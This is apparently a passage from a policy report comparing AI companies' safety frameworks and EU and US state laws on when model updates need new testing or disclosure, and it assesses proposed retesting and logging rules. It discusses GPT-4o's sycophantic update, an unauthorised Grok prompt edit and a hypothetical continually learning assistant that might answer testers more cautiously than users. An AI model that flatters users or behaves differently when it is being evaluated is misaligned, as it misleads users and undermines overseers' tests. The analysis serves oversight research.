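The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first public release. It assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The first version of the framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

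The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation to the risks the company tracks, which brings it closer to covering sycophancy than OpenAI's framework is. But the addition still concerns a capability, and a model can flatter users more after an update without becoming better at changing their minds. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether such an update met its condition for a new evaluation.

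xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets limits on test scores. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 requests that xAI restricts, and it should be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. These limits are easy to check when xAI publishes the scores. It is less clear which later changes require xAI to measure them again, and in particular whether a new system prompt does.

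| Framework | What leads to a new assessment | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, including through new conditions of use | Whether the threshold is within plausible reach |
| Anthropic | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model | Whether a model is significantly more capable |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capability | Whether a gain is material |
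| xAI | Deployment, with limits on test scores | Whether an update counts as a new deployment |

### EU duties already in force

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

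Every developer covered by these rules must keep its model's technical documentation, including test results, up to date. Regulators can ask to see this documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify which updates require a new evaluation.

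The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. A company that follows this chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains, among other things, why the company considers the model's systemic risks acceptable.

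The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change or a new discovery has materially undermined that explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28 to explain how the company meets such legal requirements, gives as examples further post-training that might materially change the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that might materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Under the Code, a company that makes the change deliberately should complete the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market.

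OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

OpenAI's summary of the first exception appears looser than the Code. Under the Code, the exception also depends on whether the model's propensities have changed, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Sycophancy is a propensity, and a model that has become much more flattering may still have the same capabilities. OpenAI's wording would therefore exempt it from an update that the Code might require.

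OpenAI also describes lighter tests that it may run to find out whether it needs new protections or an updated report, for example when it releases an updated model. This is the closest OpenAI's policies come to a routine check on every update, but the company says only that it "may from time to time" run such tests.

The Code is broader than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in one important way, because it requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it, citing influence campaigns and election interference as examples. That argument is stronger for a propaganda campaign, where the harm depends on who is using the model, than for a model that flatters all its users.

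### Who has to count computing power

The Commission also published guidelines in 2025 that set a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, but not for companies that update their own. If a business takes a model that Meta has released, for example, and trains it further with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, the Commission will normally treat that business as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties.

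The Commission treats training by the original developer, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. OpenAI's duties therefore apply to every update of GPT-6 Luna, even one below this threshold, although a small update might not require a new evaluation.

The threshold is also very high for a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens. If each token takes about the same computing power in later training, another company would have to use more than 3.3 trillion tokens to pass one third of the original computing power. Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code used only 6,000 examples. At 500 tokens each, that would be 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original training. Computing power may be a reasonable guide to who has built a new model, but it is a very poor measure of how far a model's behavior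 has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall also point out that the guideline mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes to prompts, filters and routing. More generally, they found that current rules apply mostly to the model, while users interact with the whole system around it. The Code's reference to a model's use and integrations gives regulators some room to look further, but it doesn't explicitly require a new test for a new prompt.

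### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those the developer uses for later training. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

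The law requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified." It doesn't define the term by a test score or an amount of training. Companies can therefore adapt the definition to their own models, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the framework that California requires, but it does not define "substantially modified". Its conditions for updating a Model Report apply only to models subject to EU law, and its description of lighter tests doesn't mention when California's public report is due. A customer could not use these passages to predict whether the next ChatGPT update will come with a report, though OpenAI might argue that together they explain its approach. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance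 document because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses its own, less precise meaning of catastrophic risk.

Other information under SB 53 goes only to the state and would not appear on OpenAI's website. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services their summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office.

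New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it is likely to raise the same question about what counts as a substantial modification. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

Audits under Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028. Auditors who check only whether a developer followed its own framework would have no reason to object if the framework allowed a personality update without a test. They could ask why the framework didn't require one if they also judged whether it was adequate.

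### The rules applied to four changes

The table shows what each rule would have required because of the change itself, if the rule had applied to the company that made the change at the time. "Neither" means neither a new test nor a public report. The four changes are the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, the edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide", the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, and the October 29 update that made GPT-6 Luna more concise.

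| Rule | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Claude Code, April 2026 | GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Neither | Neither | Neither | Probably neither |
| Anthropic's policy | Neither at release | Neither at release | Neither at release | Neither at release, but the next scheduled report would cover the model |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably neither | Neither | Neither | Probably neither |
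| xAI's framework | Uncertain: a test if an update counts as a deployment | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain: a test if an update counts as a deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Uncertain: possibly a test and a report to the regulator | Uncertain: possibly a report to the regulator afterward | Neither | Probably a light test at most |
| EU one-third guideline | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
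| California and New York | Uncertain: a public report if "substantially modified" | Probably neither | Probably neither | Uncertain: a public report if "substantially modified" |
| Illinois audits | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The first entry describes a real case. OpenAI adopted the current version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, nine days before it began rolling out the GPT-4o update. It had rated GPT-4o below High in every area, and nothing suggests that the update made the model much better at biology or hacking. Under the footnote on fine-tuned models, the update ordinarily needed no further safety measures, so OpenAI could release it while fully complying with the framework.

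The EU entry for GPT-4o is the hardest to judge. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Further training had also changed what the model tended to do. A regulator could reasonably argue that OpenAI needed to do a new assessment. However, the Code's trigger for a new assessment depends on the company's earlier explanation of why the model's risks were acceptable. If OpenAI had never treated sycophancy as a systemic risk, a more sycophantic model would not obviously have undermined that explanation.

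A rule that requires a test before release works only if the company knows it is releasing something. According to xAI, someone changed Grok's prompt without permission, so better definitions would not have solved the problem. xAI could have prevented the edit by controlling who could change the prompt, but a retesting rule could have applied only once xAI discovered the change. Even then, replies about South African politics do not fit easily into any company's list of catastrophic risks. The Code's category of harmful manipulation comes closest.

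It seems reasonable that no rule required a new evaluation of Claude Code, because the only known harm was to the quality of its programming. Several of these rules, including SB 53, the EU duties and an earlier version of Anthropic's own policy, were already in force when Anthropic added the line, but none of them was meant to prevent a slight decline in the quality of a programming tool.

OpenAI published an addendum on the day of Luna's update, which is more than its own framework seems to require. If the update counted as a substantial modification under California law, OpenAI had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but not the health scores or factual error rates, which were the results that got worse.

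The rules compared here focus on abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, so they can leave out changes in personality, accuracy and political content. This omission was often deliberate. The EU Code is a partial exception.

### The case for a narrow scope

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It writes that it chose this high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic also wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects.

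There is a practical argument against requiring a full evaluation after every change. Developers can change a prompt several times in a week. If each edit required the full set of tests for biological weapons, staff would spend most of their time testing changes, such as a new instruction about tone, that were unlikely to affect the model's knowledge of biology. Long reviews could also delay repairs. When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery, users were probably better off than if they had waited for a complete evaluation.

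Experts can also agree much more easily on what counts as a dangerous ability than on how warm a chatbot should be. For example, they can compare a model's answers about viruses with those of trained scientists. A government that set the correct answers to political questions could use that power to favor its own side, so companies would have good reason to resist such a rule even if they supported strict tests for weapons.

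Other laws can address some of the remaining harms, so a policy on catastrophic risk need not cover everything. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess their effects on elections and public debate. A California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### The case against it

The narrow definitions are poorly suited to harms that are small in each conversation and spread over many people. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an update to a chatbot with 500 million users seriously harms one user in a million. That would be 500 people, ten times California's threshold, but in 500 separate conversations, none of which would count as a catastrophe under the law.

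OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track have a similar limit. The harm must be immediate or impossible to put right. A user who comes to believe a delusion over several weeks doesn't fit the first condition well. OpenAI could say that the harm is reversible because it can replace the model, but replacing it would not help someone who had already acted on the belief.

The first version of OpenAI's framework came closer to covering this problem because it tracked persuasion, the category that gave GPT-4o its medium rating. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and the revised framework was in effect when it released the sycophantic update. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need a response from society as a whole. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning with its products and its investigations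 of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision as a whole, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. The newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi) disputes the argument for dropping persuasion. It accepts that society has to deal with part of the problem but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Under the old framework, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. It is hard to see why a company should stop watching for that ability just because other institutions would also have to respond to it.

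Keeping the persuasion category might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, however. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's opinions, but the updated GPT-4o flattered users by confirming opinions they already had, which a company can miss if it tests only for manipulation.

A stronger objection is that OpenAI moved behavior problems to policies that have no comparable trigger for a new evaluation. For dangerous capabilities, the company has named levels, required tests and a group that reviews the results. When it made promises about sycophancy in May 2025, it did not set a score that would stop a release or list the changes that would require it to run the tests again.

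It can also be hard to tell in advance which changes affect only personality, as the experiments with warmer models showed. A developer that classifies updates by their intended effects may exempt some from the tests that would have found their side effects.

The argument for a narrow scope is convincing for the most expensive tests. A new tone does not require a laboratory study of biological weapons. But the argument is much weaker against a binding rule that requires behavioral tests, since tests for sycophancy or bad health advice cost far less and measure something these updates are likely to change.

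## Which rules for disclosure and retesting have been proposed, and would they have worked?

Most existing rules let the developer decide whether an update is large enough to test again. Researchers have proposed limiting this discretion through measures such as measurable thresholds, logs of changed components, safety documents that apply to a single version, and warnings to users. In the GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Code cases, most of these rules would have produced a better record of what changed, but few would have prevented the change.

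### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
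| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer, or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Record the change in a log within a fixed time |

Under this proposal, the most common changes require the least work. A developer that edits one sentence of a system prompt has to log the edit but doesn't have to repeat weeks of tests. A full evaluation here means the evaluation that EU law requires for models with systemic risk.

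Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. They don't try to settle which behaviors a rule should measure or how much change it should allow, and these may be the hardest parts to agree on. A rule that required a new evaluation after a 5-point drop in coding scores would probably have missed the line that limited Claude's answers in Claude Code, which lowered the score on one evaluation by only 3 percent. A 2-point limit would catch more such changes but also cause false alarms. If a developer tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 tasks and the model solves about 70 percent of them, an unchanged model's score will move by 2 points or more about one time in three.

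The drift trigger also carries a weak duty. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed how the model talked to people, but nobody has shown that it greatly changed what the model could do or what it refused. The update would therefore probably have set off only the drift trigger, and OpenAI could have released the same model with better documentation. The capability trigger would also have to cover changes in sycophancy to catch an update like this.

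Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs, expose them to audits and reduce their flexibility. The cost matters most for small companies, but it varies greatly between the triggers. A drift check with 1,000 prompts and 500-token answers would cost $5 at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens. Running it ten times on both the old and the new version would cost $100, plus the cost of grading. A full evaluation can involve outside experts and laboratory studies, which a small company may be unable to afford.

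Lawmakers could limit the expensive duties to companies with high revenue, as California does with some of its requirements. But the number of users and what they use the product for would be better criteria than revenue. A small company that runs a companion chatbot for lonely people could do more harm with a personality update than a large company could with a change to its programming tool.

A developer that knows the fixed prompts could also tune its model to keep its answers to them stable while other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use a secret set, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. New prompts would have no earlier scores to compare with, so testers would need access to the old version of the model after the developer had replaced it.

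### What a drift score can and cannot detect

The drift score from *RADE*, the share of requests on which two versions' outcomes differ, also works if a grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Suppose a developer gives both versions the same 1,000 prompts and gets these results:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 930 | 30 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 30 | 10 |

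Both versions answered 960 of the 1,000 prompts safely, so both average 96 percent. But 30 answers went from safe to unsafe and 30 went from unsafe to safe, so the outcome changed on 60 prompts and the drift is 6 percent. If the newly unsafe answers are about self-harm and the fixed ones were rude jokes, the update has made the model more dangerous without changing its average score.

Some of the 60 differences could be random. Suppose every prompt has a 4 percent chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt. Two runs of the same version would then differ on 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 7.7 percent of the prompts, which is more than the 6 percent in the example. But if the old version always gave the same outcome for each prompt, the update would have caused all 60 differences. The developer can find out by running the old version twice and measuring how often the outcomes differ.

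The score still leaves out anything the grader does not check for, such as flattery. It also weights every prompt equally, so a new failure in a conversation about suicide counts the same as an unnecessary refusal to write a poem.

A test can also miss a change because of the prompts it uses. One that sent each prompt in a new session would have missed the caching bug in Claude Code, which affected only resumed sessions. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh set that reflects changing use, and also scoring the answers for correctness.

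Abraham and Bucknall suggest a measure more sensitive to tone. A program can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and a tester can compare the embeddings from the two versions. The comparison might well have shown that GPT-4o's answers had become gushing. But it would also pick up harmless changes, such as shorter paragraphs, and someone would still have to read the answers to judge whether the new style was harmful.

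### Logging changes without delaying repairs

A rule that required tests before every change could delay urgent repairs, such as the prompt edit that OpenAI made to reduce GPT-4o's flattery.

The component trigger avoids this problem because the developer can make the change first and disclose it afterward. A rule could also require developers to test emergency changes within a few days and undo any that fail. It would need to define an emergency narrowly, or developers might use the exception for routine updates.

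A log entry made after a short incident has ended does little for users and is mainly useful to people who investigate it later. If developers had 72 hours to make an entry, the same time that New York will allow for reporting safety incidents, xAI could have waited until both Grok episodes were over. The "white genocide" replies lasted several hours, and the outdated instructions in July were live for 16 hours. Anthropic, however, would have had to disclose the length limit in Claude Code about a day before removing it.

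A log could also help attackers. If a company announces that it has loosened a filter against questions about weapons, people may rush to test it. The exact wording of a new safety instruction could help attackers get around it. One solution is for the company to publish each change's date, component, affected products and expected effect, but give the sensitive details only to a regulator. The company could publish those details once they no longer posed a risk.

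The argument for secrecy is stronger for classifiers than for system prompts, because users have repeatedly extracted prompts from chatbots and Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its own chatbots. Even for classifiers, a company can usually say that it changed one without explaining how to evade it. If the notice is too vague, though, outside testers won't know which version to examine.

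Nobody can tell from a change log alone whether the developer has left something out. Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring the share of deployed versions that have no entry in the log, and comparing the number of changes with the number of documented updates. Both measures require outsiders to monitor the service continuously. If they found an unexplained change in a model's answers, they would have reason to ask the developer what it had failed to record.

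### Protection for outside testers

Many developers' terms of service prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They compare it to existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a fixed period. These conditions would probably exclude a company that tested a competitor's model to improve its own. They could also exclude a commercial auditor, even one working in the public interest, so lawmakers would have to define "commercial purpose" carefully. The timing of the notice matters too, because a developer that knew about a test in advance could treat the tester's requests differently.

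A safe harbor would make the other rules easier to enforce, because researchers could check a company's log without risking the access they need for their other work. It would not give them any new access, such as to hidden prompts or routing decisions, and a developer could still impose technical limits that made testing harder.

### Safety documents for one version

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a simpler proposal. A model card would identify the exact version it describes and give the date of the tests. The developer would test again whenever it released a version with new weights, a different size, a new tokenizer, a new template for formatting conversations, or a new method of training the model to follow instructions. Republishing the same weights would not require new tests.

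To find out whether old scores remain useful, researchers tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They asked each model 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, bias and safety, using three prompt formats.

Benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. Fan and colleagues simulated random variation in unchanged models and got an average difference of 2.22 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so newer models were not reliably better. On a truthfulness test, Qwen's score rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent in one generation, then fell to 24.7 percent in the next.

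These results are strong evidence against applying one model's safety scores to its successor, but weaker evidence about updates under an unchanged name, because the study compared separately released models such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Some generations also differed in size, although the average change was still 7.68 points among those of the same size. All the models were small, and four of the five benchmarks were nonstandard versions. Fan and colleagues do not extend their findings to larger models or commercial APIs, and they decline to recommend a testing schedule or a numerical limit on drift.

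Their measure also compares average scores, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. It would show no change in the example with 30 prompts moving in each direction.

Still, naming the tested version and the date takes almost no effort and would let auditors match published scores to a snapshot in the API. The rule's main gap is that it doesn't cover system prompts, filters or routing. A developer could rewrite all of a chatbot's instructions, and the weights listed on the card would still be correct.

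### Warning users about changes that matter

People who use a system every day learn when to trust it, but an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where expert users cannot explain why the current version responds to the same input differently from the previous one.

They illustrate the problem with an invented hospital program that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. Eight months after the program enters use, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the developer retrains the program. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. The program still meets every requirement, yet doctors who are used to its earlier recommendations may misjudge its advice.

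A notice about every update would not solve this, because busy doctors would soon ignore the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that developers should tell users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. The developer chooses a set of measures, such as accuracy and stability, and records the scores at launch. After each update, it calculates how far the new scores are from the launch scores:

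disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of scores at launch, mᵢ is the list after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold for disclosure. The simplest distance is the sum of the differences between the scores. If accuracy falls by 2 points and stability by 1, the distance is 3.

Comparing each update with the launch version catches gradual change. For example, if a developer must disclose a drop in accuracy of more than 3 points and each update lowers accuracy by 1 point, it would have to disclose the drop after the fourth update. If it compared each version only with the one before it, it would never have to disclose the decline.

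But this method can miss a sudden change. Accuracy might rise to 3 points above its launch level and then fall to 3 points below it in the next update. Users would see a 6-point drop, but neither version would be more than 3 points from the launch score, so the rule would not require a notice. A better rule would compare each update with both the launch version and the previous one.

Ferrario and Hatherley also recommend giving different readers different information. In the hospital example, a doctor sees a short banner about older patients and can click to see a comparison, while auditors get a full technical record. The same approach could work for a chatbot, with a short message telling people that its answers about medicine had changed and an update card giving the test results.

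The rule can detect only changes in behavior that the developer measures. If OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4o without a measure of sycophancy, the April update might have stayed under the threshold. Even with such a measure, the rule would have led OpenAI to warn users about the sycophancy, when the company could have removed it instead.

### Changes approved in advance

US medical device regulation offers another approach. Under the Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning, a company can describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep the software safe and effective as it makes them. It also has to monitor how well the software performs in real use.

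The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classifies as high-risk. If such a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the company planned it, documented it and had it assessed beforehand. Neither scheme was designed for general chatbots, but Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that companies could voluntarily apply the Act's approach to any AI system.

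Such a plan would be harder to write for ChatGPT than for a stroke program, which does one job and can be checked against patients' outcomes. A plan for a chatbot might allow changes in tone as long as the chatbot's scores for sycophancy, medical accuracy and conversations about self-harm stayed within stated limits. It could also require a separate review for some changes to training, such as a new reward signal.

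That last condition could have stopped the GPT-4o update even without a good test for sycophancy. OpenAI knew it had added a reward signal based on users' ratings, so the condition could have applied before anyone noticed a change in the model's behavior. The plan would have worked only if whoever wrote it had thought to restrict reward signals, and if the reviewers had then asked whether users might reward flattery.

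Approval in advance would also allow quick repairs, because a company could already have permission to restore an earlier version or switch to a stricter filter at any time. The main risk is that companies would write plans so broad that almost any update qualified.

### The proposals applied to the three cases

The table shows the most each rule could plausibly have achieved. "Recorded" means the rule would have left better evidence of the change but would not have prevented or shortened it.

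| Rule | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation after a capability shift | Prevented, but only if the tests covered sycophancy | No effect | Length limit prevented, if the tests were broad enough |
| New documentation after drift | Recorded | Recorded | Possibly shortened |
| Log of changed components | Prompt edits recorded | Recorded | Caching bug possibly shortened |
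| Safety document for one version | Recorded | No effect | No effect |
| Notice to users | Recorded, if the measures covered flattery | No effect | Possibly shortened |
| Plan approved in advance | Prevented, if new reward signals needed review | No effect | Length limit prevented, if the plan required broad tests |
| Staged rollout | Fewer people affected | Fewer people affected, if the software enforced it | Fewer people affected |
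| Safe harbor for testers | Little effect | Little effect | Possibly shortened |

In a staged rollout, a developer gives an update to a small share of users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, but the users in its small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI then released it to everyone over about a day. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, so a first stage of 1 percent would have reached about 5 million people. Some of them would probably have posted the same absurd answers, and OpenAI could have stopped the rollout before the other 99 percent got the update.

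A staged rollout can limit the damage from a problem that the developer's tests missed, but only if each stage lasts long enough for people to notice it. It is less useful for subtle changes. If users enjoy a slightly more flattering model, for example, the company will take their high ratings as a reason to expand the rollout.

The Grok case shows the limits of any duty to disclose. Someone willing to evade xAI's internal review, as the company said the editor did in May, would have been very unlikely to log the change. Software that blocked prompts from loading without a second person's approval could have prevented the edit. It could also have recorded every change automatically and alerted staff when the prompt changed at 3:15 AM.

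A required log would still have been valuable afterward if it had included the text of the instruction, which xAI never published.

In July, a staged rollout or a drift check on the live bot might have exposed the outdated instructions soon after they returned. The drift check would have had to message the public account on X, because the prompt files and the API might have looked normal.

Claude Code provides the best evidence of what disclosure can do, because Anthropic told users about one of the three changes, the lower reasoning setting. Disclosure let users choose the old setting, but Anthropic still took 34 days to reverse the change.

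The caching bug lasted 15 days, and a dated log of changes might have helped end it sooner. An entry for March 26 would have described only the change Anthropic intended, but it would have given users a date and a likely cause to investigate.

At least one user had the data to do this. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning from her Claude Code sessions and found that the reasoning had become measurably shallower (InfoQ, 2026). With a log of changes, she could have compared her sessions from before and after each one. A safe harbor might encourage more users to publish such analyses.

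The case also suggests that the component trigger should include any change to what the model receives, since no fixed list will include every way a developer can alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall's list covers the length limit as an edit to the system prompt and the lower reasoning setting as a change in computation. It doesn't clearly cover the caching change, which affected how much of the conversation the model still received.

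A log would have helped less with the length limit than the broad evaluations Anthropic has since promised to run for every prompt change to Claude Code.

### Models that change every day

All these proposals depend on developers releasing separate versions that someone can name and test. A model that kept learning from its users, a process researchers call continual learning, would not have such versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models and was probably still some way off.

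Continual learning changes a model's weights, and nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from them. The memory features in today's chatbots, by contrast, store information such as a user's name as text, which the developer can delete.

The Oxford analysis describes an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, which refuses to write malicious software when it is tested before release. After release, some users object to its refusals and say they are security professionals, many of them truthfully. CodeBot learns that users are more satisfied when it gives in, so it refuses less often over thousands of conversations. The original test results no longer describe it, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change its rules.

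The model could also forget its safety training as it learned new things, because the same weights store both. It might learn to recognize testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously. Testing it more often could make this worse if the model also learned from the tests.

Frequent updates cause a similar problem even when each one is a separate version. If a developer releases a new version every day and a full evaluation takes a week, users will be seven versions ahead of the one tested by the time the results arrive.

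Small daily changes are also very hard to measure. Suppose a model gives safe answers 97 percent of the time, and this rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. A developer who tested each version on separate prompts would need about 460,000 prompts per version to detect one day's change reliably. After 30 days, the rate would be 94 percent, and about 750 prompts per version would be enough to detect the total change. It is therefore much more practical to compare each day's model with a fixed, fully tested version than with the previous day's.

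The Oxford analysis outlines several possible rules, none of them fully developed:

- A limit on drift would require a new evaluation when the model moved too far from the version that passed the original tests.
- Detailed update logs would let investigators trace a change in behavior to what the model had learned.
- Developers could build models in which the parts responsible for safety stay fixed while other parts learn.
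- Regulators could monitor a model continuously and renew its approval over time.

The analysis also suggests checking, after each update, whether the parts of the model that make it refuse dangerous requests still work. Researchers would first have to identify those parts. The check might reveal damage before the model's answers changed, and it could cost less than sending thousands of prompts. But current methods mostly describe models that stay the same, and researchers do not yet have reliable ways to track these parts as a model learns.

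Developers could avoid much of the problem by changing the weights less often. *RADE* recommends keeping new facts and users' preferences in a separate memory that the developer can correct or delete. The developer would retrain the model only on patterns that had proved stable, and would test each new version before release.

A company that still wanted its model to learn every day could run two copies. One would learn from new conversations, while users talked to the other, which would stay fixed until the company had tested a replacement. Users would get improvements a week or so late, but the company would have tested them first. It would still need a faster process for urgent repairs and separate tests for changes to prompts and filters.
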